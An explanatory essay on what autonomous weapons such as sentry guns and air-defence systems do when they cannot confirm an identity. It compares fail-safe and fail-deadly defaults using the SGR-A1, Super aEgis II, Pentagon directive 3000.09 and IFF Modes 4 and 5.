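# Fail-safe and fail-deadly design in autonomous weapons: what a weapon does when it cannot confirm an identity

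## What the weapon has to confirm, and what fail-safe means

Sentry guns, air-defence batteries and armed drones can search for targets, track them and, in some modes, fire without anyone pulling a trigger. Before firing, such a weapon usually needs to confirm that its orders come from someone entitled to give them and that it is aiming at a proper target. It may be unable to do so because the operator mistypes a code, a radio fails, or the camera shows only a shape in the rain. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does then, and that action is its failure default. A fail-safe design responds to failure or doubt by not using lethal force, while a fail-deadly design responds by using it or by leaving the weapon able to fire.

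In an invented case, a soldier who has lost his patrol comes back to his post alone at two in the morning. An armed robot guards the track. It has a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and a machine gun on a turret, and is similar to Samsung's SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun. The loudspeaker plays a challenge, and the soldier gives yesterday's password because he was out when it changed at midnight. The robot has detected a man forty metres away in the dark, walking towards the post, who has given the wrong answer.

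### The person at the controls and the person in the sights

People often confuse operator authentication with target identification, probably because both can depend on a secret word. Operator authentication checks that the person commanding the weapon is authorised to do so. Target identification establishes whether the person, vehicle or aircraft facing the weapon is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. The soldier on the track has failed target identification, and operator authentication is not involved because nobody has touched the controls.

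Two terms from computer security apply to the weapon's controls. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of a person making a request, and "authorize" as granting that person access. The steps are separate, so the post's cook may prove his identity and still not be authorized to use the gun console.

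This check works well because the list of people who should pass it is short and closed. The army issued the codes and knows who holds them. A wrong code usually comes from a tired sergeant who hit the wrong key, and occasionally from someone who has captured the console. The system doesn't need to tell them apart. If it refuses the command and locks after enough failures, the thief can't use the gun, and the sergeant loses a few minutes until somebody resets it. Losing those minutes during an attack could be very dangerous, which is the main argument against locking the system after only a few failures. In either case, the person asked for control of the gun, and the refusal only withholds it.

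There is no such list for the track. The army never gave a password to the shepherd, the refugee or the enemy deserter who wants to surrender, and the returning soldier's password has expired. People also fail to answer because they are deaf, wounded or frightened, don't speak the language, or couldn't hear the loudspeaker over the wind. Attackers fail too, unless they have learned the password.

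Failing a challenge can prove little about whether someone is an attacker. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people walk up the track in a year, 95 of them harmless and 5 of them attackers. All 5 attackers fail the challenge, and so does one in ten of the harmless people, which makes 9.5. Attackers are then 5 out of 14.5, or about 34 per cent of those who fail. If a robot shot everyone who failed, nearly two-thirds of the people it shot would be harmless. On a stretch of front where half of every 100 people who approach are attackers, 50 attackers and 5 harmless people would fail, so attackers would make up 91 per cent of the failures. The challenge and the rate at which harmless people fail it are the same in both places. The difference is the proportion of attackers among those who approach, which the robot may have no way to determine.

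Designers create problems if they use the response meant for one check when the other fails. If a robot locked itself whenever somebody on the track gave a wrong password, it would leave the post undefended against anyone who stayed silent. If it instead took a wrong code at the console as proof that an enemy was there, it could kill someone over a mistyped digit.

The same distinction appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. One hazard is an "unintended engagement", in which the weapon attacks someone or something that its commander or operator never meant it to attack, such as the returning soldier. The other is interference by "unauthorized parties", as with the captured console. The Department of Defense requires system safety measures, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm either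 could cause.

### Safe for whom

"Fail-safe" has a different meaning in the lock trade, and the difference matters a good deal for weapons. An electric lock is fail-secure if it stays locked when the power fails, and fail-safe if it opens so that people inside can escape a fire. Some doors are both. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

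Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" are what a locksmith would call fail-secure. Their rule is "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) was still presenting it to computer-security students four decades after they published it. Under this rule, the system denies access by default and the designer specifies the conditions that permit it, rather than allowing access by default and trying to list everyone to keep out.

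They give three reasons for refusing access by default. First, a cautious designer should have to justify granting access rather than denying it. Second, designers of any large system will not think carefully enough about some of the objects in it, and refusing access to those does less harm. Third, a bug in a scheme that grants explicit permission tends to refuse people who should get in, which they call a safe situation because somebody will quickly detect it. A bug in a scheme that lists exclusions tends to let in people who should be kept out, and nobody may notice in normal use.

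This is very hard to argue with for a computer, but the third reason shows why it fails for the robot on the track. A user whom a computer wrongly refuses is annoyed and calls the help desk. A soldier whom the robot wrongly refuses is shot dead, though his unit will at least find him in the morning and ask what happened. If the robot shoots a shepherd, the log may well record that it stopped an infiltrator, and then the error looks like a success and nobody repairs the program. Refusal was the safe outcome in 1975 because it did little harm, could be reversed and was quickly noticed, but a shooting may have none of those properties.

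A gate can keep everyone out without hurting anyone, but a gun can deny passage only by shooting or by making people believe it will. If a weapon can't confirm who is at its controls, locking it is both fail-safe and fail-secure, because a thief can't use it and nobody gets shot. If it can't identify someone at the perimeter it guards, the two aims conflict, because the shot that keeps the post secure kills the person outside.

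The 1975 principle can work for the robot if it protects the trigger instead of the post. The designers must then list the conditions that permit a shot, and the robot holds its fire in every other case. This spares the soldier with yesterday's password and anyone the designers failed to think of. If the principle protected the post, the robot would shoot them all for lacking permission to pass. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, also applies. It holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, and their military example is a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people give the correct command. The robot would likewise fire only if an authorised operator had armed it and something had positively established that the man was hostile.

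The obvious reply comes from the people asleep inside the post. They have lives too, and an attacker who fits none of the listed conditions will walk straight in. This is a fair objection, and the terminology doesn't answer it. "Fail-safe" counts only the deaths that the weapon causes, and leaves out those it might have prevented. In some settings designers have accepted the opposite bargain. Nuclear strategists use "fail-deadly" for forces set up to retaliate even after their commanders are dead, and "fail-safe" for bombers that turn back unless an order sends them on. A landmine is a humbler example of a fail-deadly weapon, since it makes no attempt to identify anyone and goes off under whoever steps on it. (The Pentagon's directive leaves mines out of its scope.)

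The second part of the definition of fail-deadly, that the weapon is left able to fire, matters mostly at the controls. A console that still accepts commands after several wrong codes is fail-deadly, even if the weapon has not fired yet. A robot that holds its fire because it cannot identify a person is fail-safe towards that person, although it can still fire at the next one.

### What each response costs

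The robot can make two kinds of error about the man. In a false positive, it treats a friend or civilian as hostile, and the deadly result is that it shoots him. In a false negative, it treats an attacker as harmless or does not engage him, and the deadly result is that he gets through. False negatives include cases where the robot correctly labels an attacker "unknown" but does not stop him.

Designers can choose from five responses: hold fire, ask again, lock the weapon, refer the case to a human operator, or fire. The table shows the harm each would cause on the track, depending on who the man turns out to be.

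| Response | If he is a friend or civilian (the danger is a false positive) | If he is an attacker (the danger is a false negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | He stands in the dark, perhaps wounded, until someone comes | He may reach the post |
| Ask again | A few seconds, and he gets another chance to answer | A few seconds of free approach, and another chance to guess |
| Lock | This gun can't hurt him, but the post has lost it until somebody resets it | The post has lost its gun during the attack, and against everyone behind him |
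| Refer | A delay, and the operator may still misjudge him | A delay he can use, and the operator may still wave him through |
| Fire | He is dead, and nobody can undo it | No error; the attack stops if the shots hit |

Asking again and referring the decision to an operator, the middle options in the table, are often reasonable, but they only postpone the decision. If the man also fails the last retry, or the operator's screen is dead, the robot still has to hold, lock or fire. A manufacturer who says that a weapon "asks for confirmation" has therefore not specified its failure default.

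Locking is a poor response to a stranger, as the table suggests, but a good one to a wrong code. A robot that holds fire can still switch on a floodlight, sound an alarm and wake the guard, and each of these reduces the harm from a false negative without adding any risk of shooting a friend. How much they help depends on how fast the attacker is. A guard has time to reach a window if the attacker is a man on foot forty metres away, but not if it is an incoming missile. Much of the case for fail-deadly defaults rests on fast threats such as missiles, so it is weaker when applied to a man on foot.

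### Who selects the target

The failure default also interacts with how much of the decision the weapon makes. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*), so most writers use the Pentagon's terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may find them, track them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Pentagon's 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", which alarmed some readers, but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text defines an operator as a person.

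In the semi-autonomous version of the scene, the robot shows the man to a guard and does nothing until the guard picks him as a target. In the operator-supervised version, the robot picks him, and the guard can stop it. If the guard has fallen asleep, the semi-autonomous robot doesn't fire, but the supervised one may. The degree of autonomy doesn't determine the failure default, however. An autonomous robot programmed to hold fire after every failed challenge is fail-safe even when no guard is available to stop it.

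The hardware also doesn't determine which category a weapon belongs to. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can handle. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, could carry out a whole attack alone, but an operator reportedly has to make the final decision on each target. This restriction makes the drones semi-autonomous, and their owner could remove it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the targeting software behind a weapon should also count as a weapon system. On that view, the robot's crucial mistake about the soldier might happen in a computer far from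 the track.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, stresses that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a "human in the loop". A commander can exercise that judgment well before the weapon encounters anyone. Horowitz wants the military to adopt autonomy faster, but he concedes that it is easier to imagine proving that such weapons work against ships and aircraft than against individual people, a category that includes the returning soldier.

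The directive's closest thing to a written failure default is its rule on limits. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing, which amounts to hold or refer. It is much less clear whether this rule covers the soldier, because he is inside the area during the right hours and only his identity is in doubt. In its glossary, the Department of Defense also rules out the most literal reading of fail-safe, that a weapon should never engage. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission.

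A robot that selected people on its own would at least draw scrutiny under the directive. Operator-supervised weapons that defend installations are exempt from the extra senior review only if they select materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Otherwise, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need.

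These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive. The rules themselves are well documented, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies them to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore usually have to use manufacturers' claims, press reports and accidents to work out what a particular gun does after a wrong answer.

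## Sentry guns that challenge people

Human sentries had a routine for identifying strangers in the dark long before robots did the job. The sentry calls "Halt! Who goes there?" and the stranger stops and answers. The sentry lets him come close enough to talk quietly, halts him again and speaks a challenge word, and the man replies with the password. The words change every day or so, and only the unit and its neighbours know them. The exchange protects both men, because a returning soldier who hears the right challenge word knows he hasn't reached an enemy post.

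A human sentry relies on more than the password. He may recognise a voice or a limp, and he can make up new questions. If a soldier gives yesterday's password, the sentry will probably ask which platoon he is in.

Drivers approaching a checkpoint have no password, so soldiers use a graded escalation of force. They signal the driver to stop, give stronger warnings if the car keeps coming, fire a warning shot, and only then fire at the car or the driver. Each warning gives the driver another chance to stop and gives the soldiers some evidence, because someone who keeps driving after a floodlight and a warning shot seems more likely to be an attacker.

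That evidence depends on how well the driver understands the signals. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, describes green lasers that can temporarily blind people, which soldiers have long used on drivers who ignore other signals. Some American gun turrets now carry one, so the operator can shine it at a suspicious person instead of opening fire. The laser does much less harm than a bullet, but a dazzled driver can't see a soldier waving at him to stop, and a driver who hears a shot may think he is under attack and accelerate. In March 2005, American soldiers at a roadblock near Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. They killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who was bringing her home, and American and Italian investigators disagreed about how much warning the soldiers had given.

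The four steps are harder to complete when someone approaches quickly. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds, which leaves a second and a half for each step. A man on foot needs more than a minute to cover the same distance, so a sentry gun guarding a footpath can take much longer over a challenge than soldiers at a roadblock can.

### The SGR-A1 from detection to gunfire

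South Korea unveiled its robot sentry, the SGR-A1, in September 2006. Samsung Techwin, a defence and security company, built it for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide that separates the two Koreas. *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (Farivar, 2006) quotes a deputy minister who said that a single unit combined surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition. The government expected to buy 1,000 of them at $200,000 each. Manpower was one motive, and *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), a blog's copy of an Agence France-Presse report from July 2010, mentions the country's largely conscript army and falling birth rate.

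The robot first scans the ground with cameras and heat and motion sensors, and its software picks out anything that looks human. iTnews' *Samsung develops gun-toting robo-guard* puts the detection range at 2.5 miles in daylight and about half that at night, while Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, gives two miles by day and one by night. The software can tell people from animals, according to Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, but it apparently can't tell civilians from soldiers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found that sentry guns can't make this distinction because they recognise targets chiefly by heat and motion.

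Even detection was harder than the published ranges suggest. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reported that South Korea halted plans to replace guards along parts of the border after a year-long test, because the sensors had missed both refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Each soldier missed was a false negative that occurred before any password check, since a robot can't challenge someone it hasn't detected.

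The software then treats whoever it has found as an enemy. Samsung's engineers programmed it to do this for any human in the DMZ, according to Velez-Green. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, conclude that the robot therefore has no need to separate friend from foe. (The laws of war start from the other end, and tell soldiers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian.)

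Velez-Green defends the presumption by arguing that the zone is too heavily fortified for civilians to be in it, and that most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. He would not use the same program on the border between the United States and Mexico, where hardly anyone who crosses is a military threat. But StrategyPage reports that most of the people South Korea detects trying to cross the DMZ are North Koreans hoping for asylum. Both claims can be true, because few refugees may come this way and still make up most of the people who do. A robot's decision about someone in the DMZ should depend on how likely that person is to be a refugee, so StrategyPage's report counts against the presumption, although it gives no figures.

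Several accounts describe the robot asking for a password, which would serve no purpose if it treated everyone as an enemy whatever they answered. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes it as first presuming that a person is an enemy, then trying to identify them through voice recognition and an access code. iTnews says the microphone and loudspeakers are for exchanging passwords with human troops, and Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, also mentions equipment for exchanging army codes. These accounts are consistent if the robot treats a person as an enemy until they give the correct code. In that case, the password only separates South Korea's own soldiers from everyone else, and the robot would treat a refugee the same way as a commando. This is the "deny by default" rule from computer security, applied to entering the post rather than to firing the weapon.

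Descriptions of the robot commonly say that the person has only a short time to give the code, but not how many seconds. No known public source says how many attempts the person gets either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the soldier with yesterday's password would get a second try, or if the robot would even tell him that his first had failed.

iTnews reports that after a failed password, the robot can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire a K-3 machine gun. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* lists the same three options, citing South Korea's Commerce Ministry, but links them to suspicious movement and doesn't mention a password. An alarm that wakes a guard is a fail-safe response and a burst from the K-3 is a fail-deadly one, and the same robot could give either. Neither account explains who chooses between the options or whether the alarm has to come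 first. Velez-Green puts the machine gun's range at 800 metres, and rubber bullets lose their force long before that, so distance would rule out some choices.

### Whether it could fire alone

Published accounts contradict each other on whether the robot or a person chose how to respond. If the robot chose, its default when it could not confirm an identity was whatever Samsung had programmed, but if a person chose, its default was to wait.

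| Account | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|
| Samsung's advertising in 2006, as Gibson describes it | The robot can detect, question and fire on an intruder without an operator |
| Myung Ho Yoo, head of Samsung's design team, in 2007, as Velez-Green quotes him | A human "should" make the ultimate decision |
| Samsung to *Popular Science* in 2007, as Velez-Green quotes it | A person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button |
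| Lin and colleagues, 2008 | Either a soldier, or the robot in a fully automatic mode |
| Samsung's spokesman Huh Kwang-hak in 2010, as Velez-Green quotes him | The robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures" |
| SIPRI, 2017 | The robot reportedly only alerts an operator, who then takes control |

Velez-Green thinks reliable reports suggest that the robot has the automatic mode, though he concedes that nobody outside can be sure. He first cites Yoo's "should", which he takes to imply that the robot could decide but ought not to. This inference seems weak, because an engineer explaining why he had fitted a key might use the same words. Velez-Green also cites the navy study by Lin and colleagues, but its short passages on the robot refer to no test, manual or interview. He lists several news organisations too, but they may have been repeating one another.

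He discounts Samsung's denials because neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press that "killer robots" were getting. That is a fair reason to distrust the denials, but it isn't evidence that they were false. Gibson describes the change as a "rhetorical U-turn", which would be consistent with Samsung either removing the feature or just no longer talking about it.

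The sales material is more useful because Samsung wrote it for buyers, not critics. Samsung Techwin's *Samsung SGR Series*, a brochure for a version called the SGR-1, lists the weapon station as an optional extra for remote operation. After an intrusion, the operator can provide "suppression" while strike teams are on their way. The brochure also offers an acoustic device that lets staff talk to people and warn them, but it mentions no access code. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes other sales literature that calls the product a "remote controlled system". If the product had an automatic mode, Samsung would probably have advertised it. But Samsung was marketing this version to airports and power plants as well as armies, and the civilian customers might not have wanted to read about such a mode.

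The most likely explanation is that the 2006 design could have fired by itself, and that the version Samsung later sold and the army tried out left the decision to fire to a person. This is an inference, since no published manual or test report settles the question.

Sources also disagree about where the robot served. Army Technology, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reported a trial in 2010 at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ, and by 2015 Velez-Green had seen reports of several units in operation. SIPRI states that South Korea never fielded any sentry gun in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, and that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. SIPRI seems to have deduced the absence of sentry guns from the treaty rather than observed it. One of the two articles it cites for the foreign trials is titled "Machine gun-toting robots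 deployed on DMZ". By 2017, SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as retired.

Leaving the decision to fire to a person did not make the whole arrangement fail-safe. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* reports that if the operator cannot identify possible intruders through the robot's audio or video link, he can order it to fire its gun or a 40mm grenade launcher. Taken literally, this makes failure to identify someone a ground for shooting him. The robot is fail-safe in that it waits if the operator does nothing, but on this reading the operator's instructions favor firing. This is one sentence in a wire report and may well have garbled the army's actual rules of engagement, so it is weak evidence. It still shows that when a person makes the decision, he also needs rules for what to do about someone he can't identify who doesn't reply.

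Velez-Green prefers the automatic mode, with an operator who can switch the robot off. He argues that several groups of attackers crossing at once could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and that even a split second's delay can matter against a sniper. The operator could stop a mistaken robot with a signal over the communications link, or somebody nearby could use a switch on the machine. Velez-Green admits that both might fail to save the first people the robot wrongly fired on, since the operator would probably learn of the mistake from the shooting. Either method could therefore come too late for a soldier walking alone.

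### Later turrets

The South Korean company DoDAAM finished its Super aEgis II gun turret in 2010. SIPRI reports that DoDAAM originally meant the turret to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning people through a speech interface. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DoDAAM offered three modes. In the first, the operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the firing command by hand. In the second, the operator supervises the turret and can override it. In the third, the turret runs without live supervision. DoDAAM told reporters that all its customers had chosen the first mode.

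The Super aEgis II's password authenticates its operator, so the person in front of the gun doesn't need to know it. The SGR-A1 reportedly required the person it challenged to give a password, and anyone who didn't know it was in more danger.

Buyers of the Super aEgis II can apparently still change its failure default. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" as a feature. StrategyPage adds that the manufacturer can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, so that software controls the gun after an automatic detection. It is unclear whether a turret in automatic mode has ever shot anyone. DoDAAM's statement about its customers' choices is at least nine years old. Those customers include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the turret to guard air bases and other sites.

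A gun that needs a person's command to fire may also fail when the command is given. In May 2020 four North Korean machine-gun bullets hit a South Korean guard post, and soldiers there tried to return fire with a remotely controlled gun, which did not work. StrategyPage identifies it as a Super aEgis II in a concrete tower and attributes the failure to a "system problem". If correct, the identification contradicts SIPRI on whether such guns ever reached the DMZ. The South Koreans fired about 30 rounds from another weapon. Nobody was hurt, and North Korea later said inexperienced troops had fired by accident. In a real assault the same fault could have had serious consequences for the garrison.

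Israel's Sentry Tech, which the arms company Rafael completed in 2007 for the border with Gaza, reportedly has no mode for firing on its own, so it doesn't fire unless an operator decides to shoot. According to SIPRI, the turret alerts an operator, who takes control, uses its audio equipment to talk to the person, and decides from the person's reaction whether to shoot.

The US Marine Corps has picked a newer turret, the Bullfrog, for a vehicle-mounted air-defence system, under an initial prototype contract worth $6.2 million. The Bullfrog is a machine gun that autonomously finds, identifies and tracks small drones, then presents them to an operator for approval. TechSpot notes that it also appears capable of targeting people on the ground, though the maker insists that an operator must give the command to fire. A spoken challenge is no use against drones, the Bullfrog's main targets. If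 the gun were used against people, its camera would have to supply the information that a sentry gets by challenging them.

The automatic password check has mostly dropped out of descriptions of sentry guns since 2006. Where turrets are still used to talk to people, an operator usually speaks through the loudspeaker. This restores some of a human sentry's ability to ask a second, better question, provided the operator is awake, can hear the answer and isn't busy with several other turrets.

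### Who fails the challenge innocently

A soldier with yesterday's password at least knows that he is being asked for one, but a deaf man can't hear the loudspeaker and keeps walking. A motion sensor can't distinguish him from someone who heard the warning and ignored it.

At long range, people who can hear have some of the same trouble as the deaf man. According to StrategyPage, the Super aEgis II has a focused loudspeaker that can deliver a spoken warning 3,000 metres away. Sound takes almost nine seconds to travel that far, so an operator who sees someone keep walking may conclude that he is defying a warning he hasn't heard yet. Once he hears it, his voice won't carry back, so he can answer only by stopping, turning back or raising his hands.

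Wounded people may be unable to respond to a challenge. A man with a broken arm can't raise both hands, and a man who is crawling because he has been hit moves much like one who is crawling to avoid being seen. Some frightened people freeze, others run, and a soldier with a gun pointing at him can forget a password he knew an hour ago. Designers could help many of these people by requiring only that they stop, which a frightened stranger can usually do even without knowing a code. This would weaken the defence against an attacker on foot only slightly, because he gets no closer while he stands still, though he may still be able to shoot or throw something. There is some sign that simple warnings work. StrategyPage reports that people whom the South Koreans detect and warn in the DMZ usually identify themselves or turn round.

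Language is less of an obstacle between the two Koreas than almost anywhere else, although voice-recognition software built around southern speech might do badly with a northern accent. Language could matter much more in the Gulf, where most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many of them labourers from South Asia. A man who strays onto an air base there may understand neither Arabic nor English. StrategyPage mentions a few cases of people entering the prohibited zones around exported turrets, but does not report who they were or how they interpreted the warning.

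A password check is most dangerous for people who are trying to surrender. The laws of war forbid shooting someone who is clearly surrendering, so a gun that fires on its own would have to recognise the attempt. The SGR-A1 could reportedly do this to some extent. SIPRI mentions arms held high, and Velez-Green describes a person who drops his weapon and raises his hands. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the robot in a test with a surrendering enemy soldier. According to the caption, a human grants the command to fire. A staged test is weak evidence of how the gun would respond to a real deserter at night, who may have one arm in a sling or a child on his back.

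## Electronic challenge and reply between aircraft, ships and missile batteries

A missile crew can't stop and question an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second the way a sentry can a man on foot. The crew's screen shows the aircraft as a spot with a distance, direction and speed, so a friendly bomber coming home can look much like an enemy bomber on its way in. Identification friend or foe (IFF) replaces the sentry's spoken challenge with a coded radio signal, which a transponder on a friendly aircraft or ship answers automatically.

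Air forces first used IFF in the Second World War, when an aircraft broadcast an identifying number if a radar beam hit it. Anderson's *Protocols*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts that the system spread to civil air traffic control in 1952. The US Air Force worried that such wide use would make the system insecure, so it began researching cryptographic protection.

### From question to label

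The interrogator is the radio that sends the question. It normally works alongside a radar and transmits just before the radar pulse, so that the answer appears next to the aircraft's spot on the screen. In Mode 4, the older encrypted version, the question consists of a few pulses that synchronise the two radios, followed by up to 32 that carry the code.

The transponder first checks that the challenge is valid, which requires the sender to have the current secret key. It then transmits a reply that depends on both the challenge and the key. In Mode 4 the reply is three pulses whose timing carries the code. If the challenge fails the check, the transponder does not reply.

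Designers added this check on the questioner because of a wartime failure. A receiver can detect a transponder's signal from much farther away than a radar can detect an aircraft's faint echo. In January 1944 the Allies learned from decrypted messages that German operators were sending questions to the IFF sets on Allied bombers, and could follow the aircraft from twice as far away as radar normally allowed. The sets protected bombers from their own side's gunners but exposed them to enemy gunners, who were the greater danger. Some experts wanted to abandon IFF altogether, Anderson writes, because one pilot in a formation of hundreds might ignore orders and leave his set on over enemy territory.

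The interrogator needs more than one correct answer to accept an aircraft as a friend. Anderson gives a typical rate of 250 questions a second, each with a different code. If the beam stays on an aircraft for 40 milliseconds, the aircraft receives ten questions, and designers can require most of the answers to be correct. A burst of interference might match one expected answer by chance but is unlikely to match the rest. Software or an operator then labels the track, the radar's running record of that aircraft.

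A cockpit light can show the pilot whether the transponder answered a challenge. According to the American aircraft manual *TM 55-1510-215-10*, a caution light comes on if the transponder fails to reply to a Mode 4 challenge. This gives the pilot a chance to correct a setting or turn away, but the light won't help if the transponder has lost power or never received the challenge. The manufacturer Raytheon says in Army Recognition that the newer Mode 5 can show a green light when a friendly radar has challenged the aircraft and received a valid reply.

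### What an answer proves, and what silence proves

An aircraft needs a secret key to give a valid answer, so a valid answer is strong evidence that it is friendly. Silence is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because an aircraft can fail to answer for many reasons.

A valid answer identifies a friend far more reliably than silence identifies an enemy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a battery's radar picks up 100 aircraft in an evening, of which 80 are friendly military aircraft, 18 are civilian and 2 are enemy. One friendly transponder in twenty fails to answer, no civilian aircraft carries the military equipment, and an enemy produces a valid answer once in a thousand attempts. On average, 76 friends and 0.002 enemies answer correctly, so about one valid answer in 38,000 comes from an enemy. The silent aircraft are 4 friends, 18 civilians and 2 enemies. Only 8 per cent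 of them are enemies, so a crew that fired at every silent aircraft would mostly be firing at civilians.

In a war where no civilians are flying, the 100 aircraft might instead be 80 friends and 20 enemies. The silent ones are then 4 friends and 20 enemies, so 83 per cent of them are hostile, but one in six still has a friendly crew. As with the password on the track, the hostile share depends heavily on who else is about.

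*improved identification of non-targets*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, similarly argues that nearly all friendly aircraft carry trusted IFF only in all-out war, when the airspace is closed to civilians anyway. In peacetime and smaller conflicts, the airspace stays open and some friendly aircraft have no trusted equipment. This is one person's judgement, without data, but it explains why a rule that works in all-out war can be disastrous during the tensions that precede it.

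Airliners can reply with civil transponders. According to UST Media, a trade publisher covering uncrewed systems, these can send an identification code, a height or a permanent aircraft address, depending on the mode. These replies help a crew that can compare them with flight plans, but they prove much less than an encrypted reply because an enemy can imitate them without a secret key.

Friendly military aircraft can also be silent for many reasons:

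- The pilot has switched the transponder off or put it on standby to avoid giving away his position, or it has broken.
- The crew has loaded the wrong key, or the key has expired. Mode 4 codes change once a day, as Aviation Today (2019) notes, so a crew that misses the change is in the same position as the soldier with yesterday's password.
- Something blocks the signal. IFF needs a clear line of sight, and a hill or the aircraft's own wing can get in the way of the antenna.
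- Jamming drowns the exchange, or the replies of several aircraft flying close together overlap.
- The aircraft belongs to an ally who never bought the equipment, or whose equipment doesn't work with the questioner's.

Identification can also fail because of a fault on the challenging side. In June 2013 American and allied forces tested Mode 5 in a large exercise off the US East Coast, and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not come online at the start. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office, attributes this to errors in the published instructions for starting the system's interrogator. The Navy later corrected the manuals. In combat, such a fault would be especially dangerous because every friend in range could appear not to reply at once.

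### Mode 4 and Mode 5

Mode 5 keeps the question and answer but changes the signal, the cryptography and the amount of information in a reply.

| | Mode 4 | Mode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Once a day | Every few seconds |
| Content of the reply | Three pulses that mark a friend | Encrypted data, which can include the country, a platform number and a position |
| Aircraft flying close together | Replies can overlap | A random delay keeps replies apart |

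The faster code change described by Armada International makes a recorded reply useless within seconds. It also requires both radios' clocks to match, so a transponder whose clock has drifted could fail to reply even with the right key loaded.

Mode 5 has two levels. Level 1 is the basic question and answer, and Level 2 adds a position report, which the aircraft can also send without being asked. Defense Advancement's *Advanced IFF Transponder Upgraded to Support Evolving Defense Platforms* describes a new version of an American transponder with extra channels for receiving these reports. Its users could then learn where some friendly aircraft are without transmitting a question. They can also check a reported position against radar, which should show an aircraft in the same place.

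Early equipment fell well short of this. Tests had revealed false targets, poor reliability and "track swapping", according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, another Pentagon test report. In track swapping, one aircraft's identity ends up on another aircraft's track, so if a friend and an enemy crossed paths, the crew could protect the wrong one.

Mode 5 had improved by the 2013 exercise. Aircraft flew 272 of the 294 planned sorties, and DOT&E found no new faults in Mode 5 itself. DOT&E also found deficiencies when the Patriot missile system and Aegis sent the challenges, but the details are classified. This is a significant gap in the public evidence, because Patriot and Aegis are the systems in the exercise whose mistakes are most likely to bring down an aircraft.

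NATO and the American authorities set 30 June 2020 as the deadline for Mode 5 to replace Mode 4. Official documents from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the main changeover is complete, at least formally, but that prolonged testing and replacement continue. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *New Generation Identification Friend or Foe (NGIFF) National Autonomous Certification Capability (NACC)* (February 2025) set out how Italy certifies Mode 5 equipment. Testers examine each device in a laboratory, again after a contractor has installed it, and finally with aircraft in flight. The certificate covers only the configuration they tested, so a later modification may require repeating the process. Italy had one military organisation accredited to do this work.

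American spending is consistent with this. The US Navy's budget line for aircraft identification fell from $49.4 million in 2018 to a request for $3.0 million in 2026, according to HigherGov's *ID Systems*, a commercial summary of the official figures. Most of the remaining work replaces ageing parts and adds new cryptography that the National Security Agency requires. We would expect such a fall if the Navy had equipped most of its aircraft, but the budget does not show how many it has equipped.

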